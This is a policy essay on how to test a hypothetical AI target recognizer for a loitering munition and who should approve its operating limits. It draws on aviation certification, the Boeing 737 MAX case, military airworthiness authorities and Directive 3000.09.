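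The AI guidebook also describes a nearly circular problem. Methods exist for validating a simulation with a few live tests, but they can't validate it where there are no live data and the system's behavior may be highly nonlinear, which are the gaps the simulation was supposed to fill.

Simulation is more reliable for finding failures. In search-based testing, software uses the result of each run to choose the next, moving toward conditions where the system fails. Such a search might find the band at 1.3 km in a few hundred runs. If the recognizer fails in 40 of 1,000 runs, that doesn't give its error rate, because the search was steering toward failures. Testers can use the results to decide where to send a real tractor. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon provide common, validated simulation tools so that each program doesn't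 build its own. Shared tools would save money, but a flaw in one could affect every recognizer that relied on it.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Another way to test a large space is to divide it into cells and choose the cells carefully. The earlier list of five conditions for the invented recognizer could have three levels each. In a test for false targets, the condition "target variant" becomes the type of civilian vehicle:

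| Condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.5–1.0 km | 1.0–1.5 km | 1.5–2.0 km |
| Background | Open farmland | Woodland edge | Village |
| Thermal contrast | Below 1 | 1 to 3 | Above 3 |
| Obscuration | None | Up to 30% | 30–60% |
| Civilian vehicle | Car | Van or truck | Farm machinery |

Five conditions with three levels each give 243 test cells. Combinatorial testing uses far fewer, chosen so that every combination of two levels from different conditions, such as "village" with "low contrast", appears in at least one tested cell. The five conditions form ten pairs with nine combinations each, or 90 in total. Each cell contains ten of these combinations, and 11 well-chosen cells are enough to include all 90. To include every combination of three levels, 33 cells are enough.

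Testing every pair of settings works well for ordinary software with a fault that appears whenever two particular settings occur together, because a single run exposes it. A recognizer's failure is more often a higher error rate, which a single run will probably miss. The failure might also need four or five conditions at once, such as half-hidden farm machinery in a village, seen at long range and in low contrast. Testing 11 combinations would leave 232 untested, and ignoring those would again mean assuming how the model behaves between the tested ones.

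Counting combinations is more useful for checking data. The Department of Defense lists a research measure called set difference combinatorial coverage, which counts the combinations that appear in one dataset but not in another. The makers of the hypothetical recognizer trained it only on footage of farmland. Even if that footage included every range in the table, it would contain only three of the nine combinations of range and background. The makers could learn this from the labels on their footage before testing anything.

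### What the Pentagon requires of test data

The AI guidebook is advice. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures that programs have to follow. It covers operational testing, in which military testers independent of the developer evaluate a system under realistic conditions. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, the method used for the invented recognizer, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. It distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

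| Dataset | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the model | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Checking progress and tuning the settings that control learning | Developers and testers |
| Test | Assessing the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Evaluating performance in military use | Testers only |

The independent test set must share no images with the other sets, and the testers must withhold it from the developers. It must also include new kinds of examples alongside familiar ones, to test whether the model still works when conditions change. It should grow over time. Most published studies of recognizers would not meet these requirements, because the same researchers usually trained the model and chose the test images.

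The manual sets no error rate, confidence level or number of samples. Testers have to define what counts as an adequate test, and the manual only gives examples of what they might measure, such as how much the test data differ from the training data. It lists accuracy, precision and recall as example metrics, but not the false-target rate.

The manual also doesn't specify how many of the samples should be unfamiliar, or how unfamiliar. Suppose a recognizer mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles in familiar conditions and 30% in unfamiliar ones. The overall error rate is 3.9% if a tenth of the independent test set is unfamiliar, and 15.5% if half of it is. Both test sets seem to comply with the manual. Testers could avoid the problem by reporting the two rates separately. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, a test set too similar to the training data gives no information about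 new conditions, while one that is too different makes the model fail without teaching the testers much.

These rules remain incomplete. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), has entries up to July 2026 and shows no change to the manual since it took effect. For earlier testing, during development, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that formally approved policy is not yet available and refers readers to the guidebook.

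The office that issued the manual has also lost capacity. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a watchdog's finding that staff cuts had let weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. According to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), the Pentagon is also ending its public weapons-testing reports and says the cuts to the testing office will save money. The quality of an independent dataset depends on the people who collect and guard it, and a large dataset needs many of them.

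### How many trials a limit needs

The number of trials follows from a short calculation. A trial here is one encounter between the recognizer and a civilian vehicle. If the true false-target rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below p need that chance to be 5% or less, so they need

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

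For a rate of 1%, n is 299. A recognizer that mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles would have slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without an error, so a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is lower. To show this in every cell, testers need 243 times as many trials:

| Rate to rule out | Trials per cell | Trials for 243 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 14,337 |
| 1% | 299 | 72,657 |
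| 0.1% | 2,995 | 727,785 |

Trials pooled across all the cells show little about any single cell. If 2,995 pooled trials produce no errors, the makers can state with 95% confidence that the average false-target rate is below 0.1%. But each cell has had only about 12 of those trials, and 12 trials without an error rule out only rates above 22%. The average would be nearly useless to an operator deciding whether to trust a label in a village at dusk.

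The 72,657-trial test would be hard to pass. A recognizer with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of making no errors in any given cell. To have an even chance of passing all 243 cells, its error rate would need to be about 1 in 105,000, roughly a thousandth of the permitted rate. Testers can relax the rule by allowing some errors in exchange for more trials. One error in 473 trials or two in 628 gives the same assurance as none in 299. Allowing one error per cell would take 114,939 trials in total. Testers have to choose the rule beforehand, because adding trials after each error until the result passes would invalidate the 95% confidence.

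Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Under the Department of Defense's manual, developers would repeat training and checks until the model meets its targets. If the makers submit 20 versions in turn for the test in one cell, each with a true rate of 1% and each facing fresh trials, any single version has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A clean result from the twentieth version is much weaker evidence than one from the first, so an approving authority would need to know how many attempts there were.

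A recognizer that never labeled anything would have no false targets and would pass every test described so far. Testers therefore also need to set a minimum recall and measure it on real armored vehicles in the same conditions. They need to decide whether false targets or missed vehicles are worse, since the same threshold controls both. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical detector whose makers are rewarded for detecting attacks. Training then penalizes missed attacks so heavily that false alarms can make the detector unusable. A maker of recognizers whose contract rewarded finding tanks would likewise be tempted to accept too many false targets.

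The rate per civilian vehicle also leaves out errors on empty ground. A sun-warmed rock or a burning haystack can be a false target, but it wouldn't count as a trial because it isn't a vehicle. These errors have to be measured per area searched. If false targets on empty ground occur independently, searching 30 km² without one gives 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10 km². Vehicle type and obscuration don't matter on empty ground, so this test needs 27 cells and 810 km² of footage.

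### When 299 frames are one trial

A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 299 frames in about ten seconds. If it films one tractor for that long and the recognizer labels every frame correctly, the makers have learned that the recognizer can identify that tractor on that ground from that side, but they have learned little about other tractors. The calculation of 299 trials assumes that the trials are independent, whereas neighboring frames nearly always succeed or fail together.

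Statisticians can correct for this with a measure of how alike the results from one vehicle are, which runs from 0 (no more alike than results from different vehicles) to 1 (always identical):

effective trials = frames ÷ [1 + (frames per vehicle − 1) × correlation].

With a correlation of 0.9, those 299 frames count as only 1.1 independent trials. Ten frames of each of 30 vehicles provide more evidence. If the correlation is 0.5, these 300 frames count as about 55 independent trials, and a test with no false targets rules out a false-target rate above about 5%. Treating all 300 frames as independent would wrongly put that limit at 1%. A limited budget is usually best spent on one frame, or one short clip, of each of as many vehicles as possible.

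Tests of different vehicles can also be too alike. If testers film 299 tractors on one road in a single afternoon, a recognizer that relies on the surrounding ground, as Shaya's radar network did, could pass by using features that other roads may lack. The Department of Defense similarly says of autonomous systems that repeating the exact same test conditions shows how much a system's performance varies, but not how it performs across the conditions it could meet.

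Independent trials therefore require a lot of flying. If each test flight met 20 civilian vehicles different enough to count separately, the full test would take 3,633 flights, or about a year at ten flights a day with the right weather always available. Waiting for the right weather would make the test longer, and some cells might be almost impossible to fill outside winter.

### An enemy can choose the worst cell

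Averages are also misleading because an adversary influences where the recognizer operates. A recognizer might make no errors in 242 cells but mislabel 10% of civilian vehicles in the remaining one, which covers vans in villages at long range, partly hidden and with low contrast. If all cells are equally common, the average false-target rate is 0.04%. The pooled test of 2,995 trials would include about 12 from the bad cell, and the chance of recording no errors would be 28%.

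Suppose the enemy parks its armored vehicles behind village houses, where delivery vans also park. It may know nothing about the recognizer and simply want cover. The munition then searches mainly in the bad cell, where the false-target rate is 10%, or 243 times the average. The 10% rate is still correct for that cell, just as a limit-case figure for automatic landing would be.

Even a rate for one cell is an average over everything in it. Random trials could miss a particular pattern of paint or netting that fools the recognizer every time, and an enemy who found the pattern could use it on every vehicle. The Department of Defense's manual requires testing against such deliberate deception and against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data used to train or test the model. The AI guidebook expects separate tests of average and worst-case performance, with "red teams" that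 use each result to plan the next attack. A red team can prove that a weakness exists by finding it, but if it finds none, the army knows only that this team did not find one in the time available.

An adversary could also exploit civilians' exposure to errors, for example by making ordinary trucks look like armored vehicles so that the army wastes munitions on them. A false-target rate measured on unaltered trucks would not apply to these disguised ones. Peacetime trials cannot establish how often an enemy would do this, so the army would have to judge that separately and combine its judgment with the error rates.

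### Ways to shrink the test

An army that can't run 72,657 independent trials can cut the number of cells, prohibit use in some of them, accept a higher error rate, or replace some real trials with simulated ones. In the table, the narrower limit permits use only in the 27 cells that cover open farmland with nothing partly hidden. The simulation option tests those 27 cells with real vehicles.

| Option | Cells | Trials per cell | Total |
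|---|---|---|---|
| Full test at 1% | 243 | 299 | 72,657 real |
| Two levels per condition | 32 | 299 | 9,568 real |
| Narrower limit | 27 | 299 | 8,073 real |
| Looser rate of 5% | 243 | 59 | 14,337 real |
| More simulation | 243 | 299 | 8,073 real, 64,584 simulated |

Fewer, larger cells require fewer trials, but they can hide differences in performance. If one cell covers 1.25 to 2.0 km, the test gives a single rate for all those distances, so a recognizer that is good at 1.3 km and bad at 1.9 km can pass. Merging cells is reasonable where earlier tests have shown that a condition makes little difference, but not because the budget ran out.

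A looser rate is the easiest option to implement, but it puts civilians at greater risk. In the earlier example of a road with 2,000 civilian vehicles, raising the false-target rate from 1% to 5% increases the number of false targets from 20 to 100. Operators might reject most of them, but more false labels give them more chances to make a mistake. Whether that is acceptable depends on how reliably operators reject false targets, which needs to be measured in tests with operators.

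Programs will probably find simulation the most attractive option because it would keep the whole range of conditions with the fewest flights, but it also provides the weakest evidence. Real trials over open farmland can't validate the simulator for villages. A better plan would spread a few real trials across all the cells and check where their results disagree with the simulator's, but 12 real trials in each cell would still miss most differences of a few percentage points.

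The Department of Defense also recommends Bayesian statistics, which let testers combine new results with what they already believe. Testers could use results at 1.0 km to sharpen the estimate at 1.5 km, and so run fewer trials at each. But if the recognizer behaves differently at the two distances, the method produces a wrong estimate with too little uncertainty. It therefore depends on performance changing smoothly between conditions, which may not happen with learned models, according to the guidebook on AI. Sharing results across ranges seems reasonable, and Shaya's results on viewing angle are at least encouraging, but sharing them between farmland and villages seems hard to defend.

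The narrower limit is the most defensible choice because it prohibits use in untested cells and so requires no assumptions about them. Testing for it would take about 404 flights at 20 useful encounters per flight, which a serious weapons program could manage. However, soldiers would not be allowed to use the munition in villages or near trees, where the enemy is most likely to hide. Aircraft manufacturers accept a similar restriction when they certify automatic landing only up to the wind they have tested, but an airline can divert to another airport, while an army may have no safer alternative weapon. The army would need to compare the recognizer with whatever its soldiers would use instead.

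### Margin without a physical scale

An airliner's speed limit leaves room below the dive speed for gusts, slow reactions and instrument errors. Part of this approach also works for a recognizer. Suppose its makers have tested it properly out to 2.0 km and want to keep operators from accidentally exceeding that distance. At a height of 600 m, a 0.5° error in the camera angle adds about 57 m to the true range. Ground that is 20 m lower than the map shows adds about 66 m. A vehicle driving away at 40 km/h covers 111 m in ten seconds. Together these add 234 m, so the limit should be about 1.75 km.

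This margin protects against misjudging the range, but not against the model performing badly within the tested range. There is also no equivalent of air pressure from which to calculate how close the model is to failure. The confidence score is too unreliable to use for this.

An army could also apply a factor of safety to the error rate. If it can tolerate 1%, it could demand evidence of 0.5%, which doubles the trials to 598 per cell. The factor would cover modest differences between the test and real use, such as a slightly worse camera, but not a new landscape. The error rate of Shaya's radar network was 24 times as high in new scenes as in familiar ones. A structural factor of 1.5 works because engineers know roughly how much worse a load could be than the one they expected, but nobody can give such a figure for an unfamiliar village.

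The most promising kind of margin comes from testing beyond the limit. The makers could collect data out to 2.4 km, train and test on it, and still prohibit use beyond 1.75 km. If the false-target rate rose gently from 0.5% at 1.8 km to 0.9% at 2.4 km, an operator who strayed past the limit would have a slightly worse recognizer. If the rate jumped to 20% at 2.1 km, the makers would know that the recognizer failed abruptly not far past the limit, and they could lower the limit or retrain. This is similar to flying an airliner to its dive speed, though the makers would also have to test at close enough intervals to catch a narrow band of failures.

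The same method works, though less neatly, for conditions that have no numerical scale, such as type of terrain. The makers could test in orchards, vineyards and villages but permit use only over open farmland. If the recognizer did well in orchards, a map that wrongly showed an orchard as a field would do little harm. If it did badly there, the army could set a minimum distance instead, prohibiting attacks within, say, 500 m of any orchard. It could work out that distance by measuring how far a vehicle can drive during an attack and how accurate the maps are.

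## Deciding who approves the limits

The makers of the hypothetical recognizer can now propose limiting attacks to open farmland and to ranges of 1.75 km or less. But they want to sell munitions, so they have a reason to propose looser limits. A commander whose enemy is hiding in villages also has a reason to want looser limits. Approval should therefore come from someone who has neither motive and understands the test results well enough to reject limits that are too loose.

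### The civil regulator and its delegates

In civil aviation, the regulator approves the limits. Neither Boeing nor an airline can raise an airliner's maximum speed without the FAA's approval, and the FAA earns nothing from selling airplanes. But the FAA has far fewer engineers than the industry, so US law lets it delegate. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's employees examine designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. They know the airplane better than outsiders do, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

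The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this arrangement can weaken approval. Its engines were larger and farther forward than on older 737s, which made the nose too easy to raise when the airplane was already flying nose-high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. As first designed, MCAS acted only in violent high-speed maneuvers, needed two different signals to start, and moved the tail surface by at most 0.6°. Boeing later raised the movement to 2.5° at a time and extended MCAS to low speeds, where it needed only one signal, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

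In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements for permission to leave MCAS out of the crew's operations manual and training. The group agreed because it believed MCAS worked only in extreme maneuvers and didn't know Boeing had extended it to low speeds. False sensor readings then set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

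The people who agreed to the omission worked for the FAA, so delegation doesn't fully explain it, but delegation did remove a chance to catch the problem. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 final report, Boeing staff decided in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing also had a contract to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per airplane if MAX pilots needed simulator training. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

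Approval of a limit can fail in the same way as approval of a function like MCAS. Suppose an army approves the hypothetical recognizer for tracked vehicles, and its makers later extend it to trucks with mounted guns. The manual still has the 1.75 km limit and the same signature, but the false-target rate could be several times higher, because far more civilian vehicles look like these trucks than like tanks. An authority that learns of changes only from the makers might not hear about this one, or might be told it was minor.

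In 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for it, and to check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' behavior before delegating related decisions. Regulators in other countries provided another safeguard, which did not depend on American law. China's regulator grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, EASA did so a day later, and the FAA a day after that.

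### Armed forces that approve their own aircraft

Most armed forces approve the limits of their own aircraft. They have tried to make the people who approve those limits as independent as a regulator, even though those people belong to the organization that wants to fly the aircraft.

In Britain, a document called the Release to Service authorizes a military aircraft to fly and sets its limits. The team that buys and supports the aircraft recommends the contents, based on evidence from the manufacturer and from test flights. A separate Release to Service Authority, within the service that will fly the aircraft, decides on the contents and signs the document. Named senior officers, called duty holders, are personally answerable for the risk to life. The Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the Ministry of Defence but outside the three services, writes the rules and audits everyone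 involved.

Much of this structure dates from the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who assessed the aircraft's safety had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. He wanted a more independent regulator and individuals who could not pass responsibility to a committee.

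An earlier British case is closer to the recognizer because it concerned software that testers could not verify. In 1993, the Royal Air Force brought a new version of the Chinook helicopter into service although the government's test center at Boscombe Down had not been able to recommend it. A contractor had examined less than a fifth of the engine-control code, found nearly 500 anomalies and stopped. One of the helicopters crashed in Scotland in June 1994, killing 29 people. No inquiry established that the software caused the crash, so it doesn't prove the testers right, but the case does show that the service that needed the helicopters could proceed without the testers' endorsement.

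In the US Navy, engineers at the Naval Air Systems Command issue flight clearances, and specialists in fields such as structures and flight controls each have to agree to them. A permanent clearance is the aircraft's flight manual, and interim clearances cover tests and new equipment. The program manager, who has to deliver the aircraft on time, can't issue a clearance.

Canada separates technical questions from operational ones. *Borrowing from Airworthiness* (Fugger, 2020) describes the arrangement as it stood that year. The Chief of the Defence Staff designated the commander of the air force as overall Airworthiness Authority. Below that commander, a Technical Airworthiness Authority was responsible for design, manufacture and maintenance, and an Operational Airworthiness Authority for flying, training and standards. An Investigative Authority looked into accidents. The authorities' powers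 came from the Aeronautics Act, through the defense minister, so they were based in law as well as in military orders.

Canadian commanders could still put a mission ahead of aviation safety, under a principle called "Primacy of Operations". Someone with the authority to accept the added risk had to do so in writing, normally after a risk assessment. This table compares the four systems:

| System | Who signs | Who can overrule a refusal |
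|---|---|---|
| US civil aviation | The FAA, or company employees acting for it | Nobody at the manufacturer or the airline |
| British forces | Release to Service Authority of the service that flies the aircraft | In principle, the head of that service |
| US Navy | Naval Air Systems Command | In principle, the Chief of Naval Operations |
| Canadian forces (2020) | Technical and operational authorities, each in its own field | A commander with delegated authority, in writing |

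In all three military systems, the person who approves the limits and the people who want to fly ultimately answer to the same chief. This works fairly well for aircraft, perhaps because a service that ignores its engineers loses its own crews. That incentive would probably be weaker for a target recognizer, since ignoring the engineers would mostly endanger people outside the service.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

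The United States already has an approval process for some weapons with autonomous functions. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last known to have changed in 2023, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the approvers before formal development are the Under Secretary for Policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the last of these. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

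The 2023 directive gives the reviewers these main points to verify:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels" of it over the use of force | Tests have shown that the system, its controls and the training allow it |
| Time and place | The weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its operators intend, or else stop or ask them | Tests have shown that it does |
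| Failures | The design reduces the chance and the consequences of attacks nobody intended | Safeguards against failure and tampering are sufficient |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | The tests have shown adequate performance and reliability |
| Operators | Plans exist for training and doctrine | Trained operators can understand the controls and switch the weapon on and off |
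| Law | Preliminary legal review | Final legal review |

The officials who sign are senior enough to refuse a military service, and they have to review a weapon twice. But the directive sets no maximum false-target rate and doesn't require a document like a flight manual, with numbered limits that bind the operator. A weapon could pass both reviews and reach a brigade with its limits scattered across training slides.

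The review has exemptions, according to the DoD ManTech website's account of the 2023 update. One covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The invented munition would probably qualify, because an operator decides on every attack. It would still need ordinary testing and legal review, but the senior officials would not have to approve its limits. If the makers added a mode that let it attack on its own, the exemption would no longer apply.

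Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense described the 2023 revision as a clarification. It turned a vague review into a procedure that program managers could follow, without adding major restrictions. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was partly meant as permission to proceed.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that requires the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was September 3, but no revised version seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules but may not be current.

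Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would keep a fast rewrite from weakening the safeguards. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians, and said enemies might deliberately trigger such incidents in hastily fielded weapons. Congress may also act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a less detailed House bill that leaves more to the Pentagon, with final passage uncertain.

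The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to have partly operating by October 2027. Its approved mission includes building unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a November 30 memo as saying that the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't legislate. The memo doesn't give the new command the power to approve its own weapons' limits. If the command received that power, it would have the same conflict of interest as a manufacturer's delegate and would also be working to a wartime schedule.

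### Certifying the weapon instead of controlling the shot

The directive relies on "appropriate levels of human judgment". Campaigners for a treaty prefer "meaningful human control", which the advocacy group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks both sides look for human control at the wrong moment. Her paper *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

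Cummings argues that the most meaningful decisions come before an attack, when people choose which targets to attack and under what conditions. Her argument starts with how badly people perform during the attack itself. In 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. An investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. The pilots had full control of their missiles, and by most definitions that control was meaningful, but they were short of time and information, as people in combat usually are.

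She would require two layers of certification. In the first, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate. In the second, the weapon's makers and the service that buys it prove that the weapon can identify that kind of target better than a person could in similar circumstances. She thinks a Tomahawk cruise missile attacking a well-mapped building already meets that standard. In 2019 she judged that learned vision systems looking for moving targets did not meet it and would not soon. If one ever did, she believes armed forces would be obliged to use it.

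This standard is close to the one aviation applies to automatic landing, which must be at least as safe as manual landing. It also gives an approving authority something to measure, which "meaningful human control" does not, and it shifts the burden of proof. Cummings points out that American arms makers are indemnified against battlefield accidents, and she wants to end that protection.

However, testers would have to compare the weapon with people separately for each set of conditions. Suppose human observers mistake 2% of civilian vehicles for armored ones everywhere, while the invented recognizer mistakes 0.5% on farmland and 5.5% in villages. If 90% of the test vehicles are on farmland, the recognizer makes fewer errors than people overall but nearly three times as many in villages. A certificate based on this test should permit use on farmland and prohibit it in villages. The better-than-human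 standard can therefore be used to set limits as well as to approve or reject the weapon.

Certification can fail at the first layer too. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away, and killed three journalists. The bomb hit the coordinates it was given, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong ones and the review failed to catch the mistake. Cummings acknowledges such errors and replies that at least the line of accountability is clear. That is true, but a flight manual is supposed to prevent accidents as well as establish who is to blame.

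Her proposal is weakest on who would check the proof. She wants industry and the armed services to certify their weapons to international standards that nobody has written yet, but both groups want the weapons in service. The 737 MAX suggests that even a good standard would not be enough unless someone outside both groups applied it.

### Canada's authorities, applied to weapons

Fugger, a major in the Canadian forces, gives a fuller answer to the question of who would sign. The advocacy group Article 36 had expanded meaningful human control into six principles. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent; users should have accurate information; people should be able to intervene in time; and someone should be accountable. Fugger observes that these principles don't specify how predictable or reliable a weapon has to be. He proposes giving named people the authority to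 decide, as Canada did for aircraft.

A senior officer would oversee the whole program. A civilian Technical Authority would judge whether the algorithm was "built right", including its reliability, predictability and transparency. Fugger wants a civilian because few military personnel are AI experts, and those few soon move to other posts. Operational Authorities would judge whether it was the right weapon for the task and whether its users had enough training. He suggests one each for the navy, army, air force and special forces, and perhaps a fifth for information and cyber operations. The Technical Authority could accept technical risks but not operational ones.

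For the hypothetical munition, the Technical Authority might certify a false-target rate below 1% on open farmland out to 2.0 km. The army's Operational Authority would then allow a margin for moving vehicles and inaccurate maps, and approve the 1.75 km limit. Neither authority could do the other's job. An officer who wanted to use the munition in villages would have to ask the Technical Authority for evidence that doesn't exist, and the request would leave a record.

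The scheme has advantages over the US directive. It covers a weapon throughout its life instead of at two reviews, and it makes someone who is not in charge of the fighting responsible for technical doubts. It would also leave existing authorities for ships, vehicles and aircraft in place, since the new authorities would govern only the learned or autonomous part.

Fugger would also let commanders accept more risk, as they can with aircraft. He argues that even an extremely high risk could be acceptable if the military advantage outweighed it and a commander with the right authority signed. This is defensible for aircraft because the commander is usually weighing a mission against the lives of volunteers under the same command. With a recognizer, most of the added risk would fall on civilians, who gain nothing from the mission. The laws of war already prohibit attacks expected to cause excessive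 harm to civilians, and a commander can't waive that rule. But estimating the harm requires a false-target rate, and there is none outside the tested conditions. A commander who approved using the munition in an untested setting, such as a village, wouldn't know how much risk they were accepting.

His paper also assumes that autonomous weapons keep learning, so one might be less safe after a mission than before it. He would repeat the risk assessment to deal with this. EASA's approach for aircraft is stricter and probably better. It excludes models that learn in service, so the model in use is always the one the authority approved.

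### Setting limits mission by mission

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) accepts much of the existing process for developing weapons but finds that it offers little guidance for the soldiers who will use them. Directive 3000.09 uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times but never spells out what a commander has to do before launching an autonomous weapon. Deveraux proposes rules covering certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

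Certification here applies to people. One organization, such as the Army's artillery or aviation center, would own the doctrine and training for autonomous weapons. Operators would earn a formal qualification by passing classes and simulated missions, as the soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes do. Who could authorize a launch would depend on the weapon. A division or joint task force might control weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion might control less contentious ones. Deveraux warns against keeping the decision at the top, because a weapon that needs the defense secretary's permission is useless to a battalion under attack.

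He would leave most restrictions to the staff who plan each mission. They would work through a checklist covering flight paths, the area of attack, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. He concedes that a general rule allowing attacks only on easily recognized targets, such as air defenses and tracked vehicles, would answer the most pressing international concerns, but he thinks it would make the weapons much less useful. He prefers to prohibit certain actions explicitly and let commanders judge the rest.

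There is a good case for letting a planning staff set the limits, because it knows things that a test center can't, such as that the harvest began on Monday and the fields are now full of combines. It can draw a 4 km by 6 km box around an enemy column and limit the munition to three hours inside it. Most of the conditions that vary over a year stay nearly fixed in that time. General rules written for every war would have to assume much worse conditions, and so would prohibit many safe uses.

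But the staff can't discover a model's weaknesses by planning. If the invented recognizer mislabeled tractors in one narrow band of distances, nothing on a map or in an intelligence report would reveal it, and even a staff with a perfect checklist would send the munition into a field of tractors. A brigade that plans 40 missions a week also has to decide on restrictions 40 times, often at night and in a hurry, whereas an approving authority has to get a general limit right once.

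The two kinds of restriction are compatible if the approving authority sets outer limits for every mission and the staff can tighten but not loosen them. Airlines already do this when they set a lower crosswind limit than the manufacturer's. Deveraux allows for some overarching restrictions, so this would be a change of emphasis more than a rejection of his scheme. However, he tends to favor letting the commander decide when a general limit interferes with a mission, whereas the flight-manual model tends to leave that decision to the approving authority.

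Under his fourth heading, he borrows directly from aviation. After an unintended attack, the unit would have to report it, and outside organizations would take part in the investigation. The findings would go to everyone who develops, tests or uses the weapon, perhaps through a database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation mishaps. An approving authority would need these findings more than anyone, since it has few other ways to learn that a limit it approved was wrong.

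### No regulator outside the armed forces

All of these proposals leave approval with the people who build, buy or use the weapon. Civil aviation can do better partly because a manufacturer can't sell an airliner without a certificate, and partly because each country's regulator decides separately. No foreign authority can ground an army's munitions the way China and Europe grounded the 737 MAX.

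Other countries have some leverage. Gallego points out in his letter that an incident could lead a host nation to restrict American access, bases or overflight. A host could also set conditions in advance, for example by refusing to let a recognizer operate near its towns until it has seen the test results. But it would first have to know the weapon was there, and Gallego asks whether the Pentagon has told allies about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory.

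An international agreement could in principle create common standards, or even an outside reviewer. In November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a week to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted talks on an agreement to begin by the end of the year.

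The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The chair, Julien Thöni, described it more generously, as an agreement by 128 states to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any one country can stop them.

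Each state will probably keep approving its own weapons until at least 2028. Even if the talks produce an accord, it might not cover the invented recognizer, because the talks concern weapons that attack without human control and an operator decides on each of the recognizer's attacks.

Without an outside regulator, a government could put the approving authority under a different minister or have it report to the legislature. The authority's budget and its officials' promotions should not depend on the service that wants the weapon. Britain's Military Aviation Authority is a partial example. Under any such arrangement, the authority would be less independent of the service than the FAA is of an airline, but it would be harder to overrule than an engineer inside a program office.

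### Approvals that nobody can see

Secrecy makes the lack of an outside regulator worse. Airlines, pilots and courts can read an airliner's limitations, and investigators publish reports on its accidents. But DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09 and to which weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have ever refused a weapon, or what limits they attached to those they approved.

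Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy could exploit a recognizer's limits. But much of what outsiders would want to know would not help an enemy, so an army could publish who signed the approval, how many versions of the model failed first, whether anyone overruled the testers, and how many unintended attacks it has investigated. It could show the limits to legislators or inspectors with security clearances. Far fewer people would see them than read accident reports, and those people might never hear from anyone on the ground who saw what the weapon did.

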